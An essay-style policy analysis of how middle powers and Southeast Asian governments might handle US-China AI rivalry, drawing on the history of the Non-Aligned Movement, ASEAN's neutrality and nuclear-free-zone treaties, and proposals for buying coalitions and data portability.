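For a country in that position, aligning with one power may be the better choice. A single partner supplies a working system, trains people to use it and fixes it when it fails. The government avoids the expense of running duplicate systems, and a state facing a serious security threat may also want a protector. Chatham House accepts that alignment can be the most rational choice for such countries, provided they put the terms in writing and keep enough expertise to leave.

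Its example, the United Arab Emirates, did well from the arrangement. The country became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme, and gained access to advanced models. The Emirates and the United States also plan a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. But the Emirates had capital and energy that American companies badly wanted. A poorer state would have much less to offer, and its bargaining position would weaken further once it had rebuilt its hospitals' software around one supplier.

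The June suspension also weakens alignment's central promise of secure access. The American directive applied to foreign nationals, and the resulting shutdown affected users in allied countries as much as anyone else. Defenders of alignment can fairly reply that the government soon changed course, and that a close partner is better placed to complain than a country without close ties. A written guarantee of continued access would be a stronger answer, but neither the published parts of the San Francisco Declaration nor the June episode suggests that Pax Silica members have one.

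Brookings instead argues that middle powers should preserve their choices by keeping enough capacity, bargaining power and portability (the ability to move data and software to another supplier) that depending on others does not make them subordinate. They would work inside Pax Silica where interests coincide and otherwise build their own systems alongside it. Brookings sees the most promise in AI for factories and critical infrastructure, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price.

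The proposal is mainly for Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Brookings estimates that it would take several hundred billion dollars over several years. Even that would not end dependence on American technology. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export policy. Southeast Asian governments cannot copy a programme of this size, but they can negotiate for data portability. A contract clause that lets a ministry take its data away in a usable format costs little if the ministry demands it before signing.

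### What happened to the swing states

Tran's study of South Korea, Singapore and India gives the most optimistic account of middle powers' influence. It calls them technological swing states, meaning countries with real technical capacity and enough flexibility that both great powers want to keep close ties with them.

South Korea hedged by delaying the effects of US export controls on its chipmakers. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but they lasted only as long as the United States allowed, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw them.

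Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects and makes its standards useful to all of them. India relies more on influencing how AI is discussed. At the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, it steered the discussion towards development and inclusion, and Tran expected its 2026 AI summit to do the same. The New Delhi Declaration, with its emphasis on access and its American and Chinese endorsements, bears out that prediction.

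Since then, all three countries have signed the San Francisco Declaration, and none has joined WAICO. They still trade with China, and signing a declaration does not stop them from hedging. But if swing states are valuable because either side might win them, these three are now less valuable. Tran acknowledges that three cases cannot support a general causal theory. The three countries are also in unusually strong positions. South Korea makes memory chips that the world cannot do without, and no other ASEAN member matches Singapore's reputation in AI governance.

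For most Southeast Asian governments, the realistic choice is a cheaper mixture of taking training from both powers, avoiding exclusive contracts, and keeping an openly available model ready on hardware they control for a few essential services. Chatham House's third strategy, sharing, would help with the parts that none of them can manage alone. For instance, ASEAN's health ministries could agree on one portability clause for all their contracts, which would apply equally to American and Chinese companies.

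## The Non-Aligned Movement as a model

Some writers want smaller states to form a bloc that sides with neither the United States nor China. Their model is the Non-Aligned Movement, which Yugoslavia and a group of mostly newly independent countries founded in 1961, during the Cold War. The movement now has about 120 members, including all eleven ASEAN countries.

### From Bandung to Belgrade

In April 1955, delegations from 29 Asian and African countries and colonies met in Bandung, Indonesia, to oppose colonialism, racism and poverty. They were not yet a non-aligned group, since they included communist China as well as Pakistan, an American ally. Knowledge at Wharton and some other advocates of an AI version of the Non-Aligned Movement nevertheless trace the movement to this meeting.

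Homer Jack, in *Belgrade* (1961), explains why no second Bandung conference had followed. Several of the original organisers were reluctant to form a bloc and did not want to decide whether to invite the Soviet Union. Jack, an American campaigner against nuclear weapons, attended both Bandung and the 1961 conference in Belgrade that launched the movement.

The main organisers in 1961 were Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia, Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt and Jawaharlal Nehru of India. *Belgrade, The 1961 Non-Aligned Conference* (Ancic, 2017) summarises historians' views of their differing motives. India and Egypt felt alienated by the West. Yugoslavia had fallen out with the Soviet Union and did not want to depend on the United States. It also hoped to bargain with both blocs and sell more to developing countries. Albania's ambassador, Beqari (1961), told his ministry in *Report on the 1st conference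 of the non-aligned countries* that Tito and Nehru wanted to reduce China's influence in Asia and Africa. He was not an impartial observer, since Albania was hostile to Yugoslavia and close to China. Still, inviting countries based on their foreign policy instead of their continent did let Yugoslavia in and keep China out.

The organisers met in Cairo in June and settled on five criteria for invitations. A country had to follow an independent policy of coexistence and non-alignment, or be moving towards one, and consistently support movements for national independence. It could not belong to a multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of great power conflicts". The last two criteria allowed bilateral military agreements, regional defence pacts and foreign bases as long as they were not agreed in that context.

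Non-alignment therefore differed from neutrality. A neutral state such as Switzerland stays out of other countries' wars, while the governments at Belgrade often took sides, above all against colonial rule, as the second criterion required. They refused a standing commitment to either bloc, though even that rule was flexible in practice, since Cyprus attended with British bases on its territory and Morocco with American ones.

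Twenty-five governments took full part, and Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador sent observers. Nigeria, Togo and Upper Volta publicly turned down their invitations. Yugoslavia paid for most of the conference. The others shared the cost of translation and transcription, with India paying 25% and several of the smaller states 1.21% each. ASEAN requires equal contributions from its members, which is a much heavier burden for the poorest.

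### What the movement won and lost

The Non-Aligned Movement did best in bodies that decided by vote. Every member had one vote in the UN General Assembly, and decolonisation kept adding members. The leaders at the second conference, in Cairo in 1964, noted in their declaration that nearly half of the world's independent countries had taken part. By the late 1980s the movement had more than 100 members, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

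Ancic credits the Belgrade conference with drawing attention to how few Asian and African states sat on the UN's main bodies, which eventually led to a larger Security Council and a larger Economic and Social Council. But the Security Council's five permanent members kept their vetoes. The movement also helped prepare the way for the Group of 77, through which developing countries negotiate on trade and development.

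The campaign for a New International Economic Order had a similar result. The movement's leaders demanded it at their 1973 summit in Algiers, and the General Assembly adopted a declaration on it the following year. Developing countries wanted better prices for their raw materials, more control over foreign companies, and easier access to technology. Very little of this plan took effect. Only six states voted against a charter of economic rights later in 1974, but they included the United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany, whose markets and money the plan depended on.

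The movement had even less influence over weapons. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing just as the Belgrade conference opened, and the participants, who had criticised Western powers freely, said little about it. Jack, who sympathised with them, called this "a curious and dismaying double standard". The participants wrote to President Kennedy and Premier Khrushchev appealing for peace, and meetings with both sides followed, but they had nothing to offer or withhold that would have stopped the tests.

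Members also wanted different things from the start. Nehru wanted the conference to concentrate on war and peace between the blocs, while the more radical African governments cared most about colonialism. The historian Vijay Prashad, whom Ancic cites, thinks the members were too diverse to agree on an ideology, so the movement became a "sub-United Nations" limited to disarmament and UN reform.

Many members were closer to one bloc than the movement's name suggests. Cuba, a founding member, hosted Soviet nuclear missiles a year after the movement's first summit in Belgrade. India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. The Philippines and Thailand joined the movement in the 1990s and remained American treaty allies. Economic interests also divided the members. When oil exporters raised their prices sharply in 1973 and 1974, poorer members that had to import oil were among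 the worst hit.

### Proposals for AI non-alignment

*Digital Cold War* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026), by the Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha, makes the most practical of the recent proposals. It starts with Manus, a Singapore-based company whose AI agent carries out complex tasks by itself. Meta bought Manus in December 2025, but China later forced Meta to undo the purchase because Manus had deep roots in China. Nugraha concludes that a company's legal address no longer determines which government can claim its technology. A country in Africa or Southeast Asia could keep good relations with both the United States and China and still have hospitals and payment systems that depend on one of them.

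Nugraha's "digital non-aligned movement" would have three tasks. Governments would first find out which cloud companies, models and security vendors their essential services depend on. They would then train regulators, company boards and universities to understand the risks, and finally bargain with suppliers together. Nugraha does not think most developing countries need a frontier model of their own. He also warns against creating "another ceremonial platform", which is roughly what many critics think the original movement became.

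In *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2026), Martin Tisné argues that no country except the United States and China can hope to control every layer of AI, from chips and cloud services to models, data and applications. He says the other countries should build and share an open set of tools that anyone can use, study and modify, and adapt it to their own needs. He thinks models are becoming interchangeable for most public services, so good local data and well-designed applications matter more than having the most powerful model. He offers the plan as an answer to Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's call in Davos for middle powers to work together.

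Openness would give these countries some protection against policy changes by a developer or its home government, because a government that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them. It would still need chips and depend on others to publish new models. The developer also cannot recall an open model when someone finds a dangerous flaw, and users can remove its safeguards. Tisné's proposal deals much more with who controls AI than with how to make it safe.

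The idea got most of its publicity from the title of a June 2026 opinion article in Nikkei Asia, *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*. Garcia-Herrero and Dutta were responding to the American order that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Governments could either protest or try to outspend the two powers, and they found both options unconvincing because no other country can rival either power alone. They therefore want countries to cooperate.

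Their main worry was justified, but their description of the order needs some correction. They write that Washington gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off every country except the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such deadline, and the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The American government lifted the controls about three weeks later, after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls, and that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

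Others use the comparison more loosely. Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* describes the Indian government as eager to show off a version of its Cold War non-alignment in New Delhi. An article in Common Dreams calls for developing countries to lead on AI rules as the movement once led on other questions, and suggests working through bodies such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. China and Russia are both members, so it would be an unusual choice for a non-aligned project.

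### The Belgrade criteria applied to AI

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the arguments for comparing today's rivalry with the Cold War and finds many ways to challenge them. One difference is that the American and Soviet economies were largely separate, whereas American and Chinese technology companies share many suppliers and customers. A country that wants to stay out of both camps therefore has a harder time telling where each one ends than it would have had in 1961.

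The table adapts the five criteria of 1961 to AI. The middle column is hypothetical, and no government has proposed these rules.

| Criterion in 1961 | Possible AI version | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent policy of coexistence and non-alignment | Declared policy of working with both powers on AI | Almost any government |
| Support for independence movements | Support for other countries' access to AI | Almost any government |
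| No multilateral alliance tied to great-power conflict | No membership in Pax Silica or WAICO | Thailand and Timor-Leste, among ASEAN's eleven members |
| No bilateral military pact tied to great-power conflict | No trade agreement requiring a country to copy one power's technology restrictions | Probably not Malaysia, if its 2025 agreement with the United States is in force |
| No foreign bases tied to great-power conflict | No essential service that one foreign government could switch off | Few governments, and many would not know |

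The rule in the third row would prevent an AI movement from forming because it would exclude India and Indonesia. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, and Indonesia, the host of Bandung, helped found WAICO. Organisers could loosen the rule, as their predecessors did for military bases, and admit any country that had not promised exclusivity to either power. Both countries could then join, but members of the two coalitions would be negotiating for a movement that was supposed to be independent of both.

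The problem in the last row is harder to fix. A military base requires a government's consent, and everyone can see it. The Philippine Senate rejected a new bases treaty in 1991, and the last big American base in the country closed the following year. Foreign AI systems, by contrast, enter a country through many separate decisions. A bank buys one model, a hospital rents another through a cloud company, and a ministry's accounting software adds a third in a routine update, so parliament has no treaty to reject. Banning all these products would mostly hurt the country's own citizens, whereas closing a base mainly hurts the foreign power. Nugraha is therefore right to put mapping first.

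In 1961 non-aligned countries worried mostly about great powers that wanted to come in, but a supplier can also leave. The June 2026 order took away something that countries had been using. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) had already warned that once the two powers had settled on their strategies, they might leave other countries little room to choose their own path.

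The analogy works better for bargaining with rival suppliers. When the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Nasser eventually got the money from the Soviet Union. An Indonesian ministry that can run an open Chinese model has a similar alternative if an American company raises its price. However, Nasser did this before the Non-Aligned Movement existed. This kind of bargaining depends on having a second supplier, and solidarity among governments helps only if they buy together.

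UN votes also achieve less for AI than they did for decolonisation. A majority can create a scientific panel, give developing countries places on it, or ask for a report on financing. A united movement could probably win more such decisions, but it could not gain access to a frontier model by voting. According to Mail & Guardian's *How Waico is democratising AI* (2026), an opinion article that strongly favours China's approach, two countries have about 90% of the world's specialised AI data centre capacity. A few companies hold most of the technical knowledge. The leaders at Belgrade could write to Kennedy and Khrushchev because they controlled the weapons. A letter about AI would also have to go to people like OpenAI's Sam Altman, who attended a Security Council meeting on the subject in September 2026.

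Countries did make some large requests at the General Assembly that month. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI and South Korea proposed a global hub to spread AI's benefits. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Of the three, only Pakistan belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. Türkiye is in NATO and South Korea is an American ally, so a campaign limited to non-aligned countries would lose some natural supporters.

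Pakistan's warning also points to a disagreement that such a movement would have to settle. Some members would want the leading companies to slow down because of the dangers, while others would suspect that a slowdown was meant to keep their countries behind. The original movement usually managed such disagreements by adopting long texts that included every member's position.

### Southeast Asia's neutrality and nuclear-free zones

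Southeast Asian states have twice tried to keep great-power rivalry out of the region by declaration. On 27 November 1971, ASEAN's five founding members (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand) declared in Kuala Lumpur that they would work to make Southeast Asia a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality, free from interference by outside powers. Malaysia had wanted the great powers to guarantee the region's neutrality, but the declaration contained no such guarantee and did not oblige anyone to change existing arrangements.

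The five governments did not change their military arrangements with outside powers. American forces were using bases in Thailand and the Philippines for the war in Vietnam, and Malaysia and Singapore had just entered a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The declaration gave the members a shared position to cite and probably helped them trust one another. Foreign forces left later for other reasons, such as the end of the war and the vote in Manila.

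The second attempt was a binding treaty. Ten Southeast Asian states signed the Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone in Bangkok on 15 December 1995, and it took effect in March 1997. They promised not to develop, acquire, possess, station or test nuclear weapons. Each member can decide whether to let foreign ships and aircraft visit, so American allies could join without ending US naval visits.

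A separate protocol is open to the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. By signing, they would agree to respect the treaty and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members or within the zone. As of October 2025, none had signed, though China has repeatedly said it is ready to. The others have mainly objected that the zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones (waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore), which could affect their navies, and that the promise not to use nuclear weapons is too broad. A signing planned for 2012 fell through when some of the powers wanted to attach reservations.

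The treaty still binds the Southeast Asian members, because only the promises from outside powers depended on the protocol. ASEAN could divide its AI rules in the same way. Its members could agree, without outside permission, to buy only systems that independent testers may examine. Requiring the United States and China to warn the region about dangerous incidents would need their consent, which might take decades. If one agreement includes both rules, the purchasing rule should take effect even if the warning requirement has not.

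But the nuclear ban was an easy promise for countries with no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any. If an AI developer refused an inspection, a ministry that already relied on its model would find it hard to give the model up.

For years ASEAN hoped to get all five signatures on the protocol together, but by 2023 its leaders were considering letting a willing power sign alone. An AI protocol could allow this from the start, so that the first signature would put some pressure on the other powers. But if China signed first, American officials might treat the text as a Chinese project. ASEAN would also have less time to build a common position than it had in the 1970s. In NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), the foreign policy scholar Dylan Loh says it is not new for the two powers to press the region to choose, but they are now "much more prepared to do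 so publicly".

### Small coalitions of middle powers

Several researchers think that middle powers should work in smaller groups, with each member contributing something the others need. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, makes this case and recommends "balanced interdependence", in which several countries jointly make a product and none of them can easily coerce the rest.

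Her argument depends on the AI supply chain being spread across many countries. Germany and South Korea, for example, purify about 69% of the silicon for China, although China produces the most raw silicon. In photonics, which uses light to move data between advanced chips, a French company supplies the base material, an Israeli company the wafers, and American and Swedish companies the lasers. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. Each country has something to bargain with, whatever its size or military budget.

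Another weakness of the photonics example is that one of the four companies is American, so the coalition could not resist an American government decision that applied to that company. Liu's other cases show how quickly such dependence can lead to coercion. Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, which suggests that a country that uses its position in the supply chain to coerce others may soon lose that position.

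*How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* (Low, 2025) also advises countries to find a niche. Low's model is Singapore, where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei. He accepts that other countries cannot copy Singapore's wealth and efficiency, but thinks they could specialise in regulation, training or applied research. Aleksei Turobov, another Bennett School researcher, argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) for cooperation across many forums that work on the same practical problems without first adopting uniform rules.

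Canada is the clearest example of a government trying to lead such a coalition. It has issued a joint declaration with Germany, launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, and was one of the six states that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, welcomes the ambition but points out that Canada went to the New Delhi summit without a functioning AI law, because its last attempt, Bill C-27, had died after years of controversy. The centre argues that middle powers will be credible only if they enforce rules at home, and could start with existing laws on competition, consumer protection and public purchasing.

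They would have to do so under pressure. The centre cites a study of submissions to American trade negotiators in which ten technology lobby groups made 260 complaints about rules in more than 40 countries. Governments with the same rule can refuse together when one alone might give way. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* adds that middle powers have to build safety frameworks with the same Silicon Valley companies they want to depend on less.

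A coalition that buys together does not need to be very large. Suppose that letting auditors inspect a product would cost its vendor $8 million a year, and that each government's contract earns the vendor $3 million. If two governments threaten to leave unless the vendor agrees, it risks losing $6 million and can afford to refuse. If three do, it risks losing $9 million and should agree. A group of ten is safer, because eight members would have to drop the demand before the vendor could afford to refuse. With these invented figures, having some spare members is useful, but this assumes that all of them want the same clause and would really leave, which becomes less likely as more governments join.

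In *SA needs to get its AI act together*, Abba Omar (2026) calls for South Africa to join a group of "tech middle powers" with India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Australia and Brazil. The list includes members of the American and Chinese coalitions, which would cause trouble if the group tried to share chips or sensitive technology. This division would matter much less if they shared test methods or wrote the same audit clause into their contracts.

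The main objection to small coalitions is that they leave out the countries with the least to offer. The Non-Aligned Movement gave Nepal the same standing as India, whereas a group of photonics makers has no reason to invite Laos. Supply-chain coalitions cannot really solve this problem, but buying groups could. Laos has hospitals that need software, and a vendor that wants the group's business would have to offer Laos the same terms.
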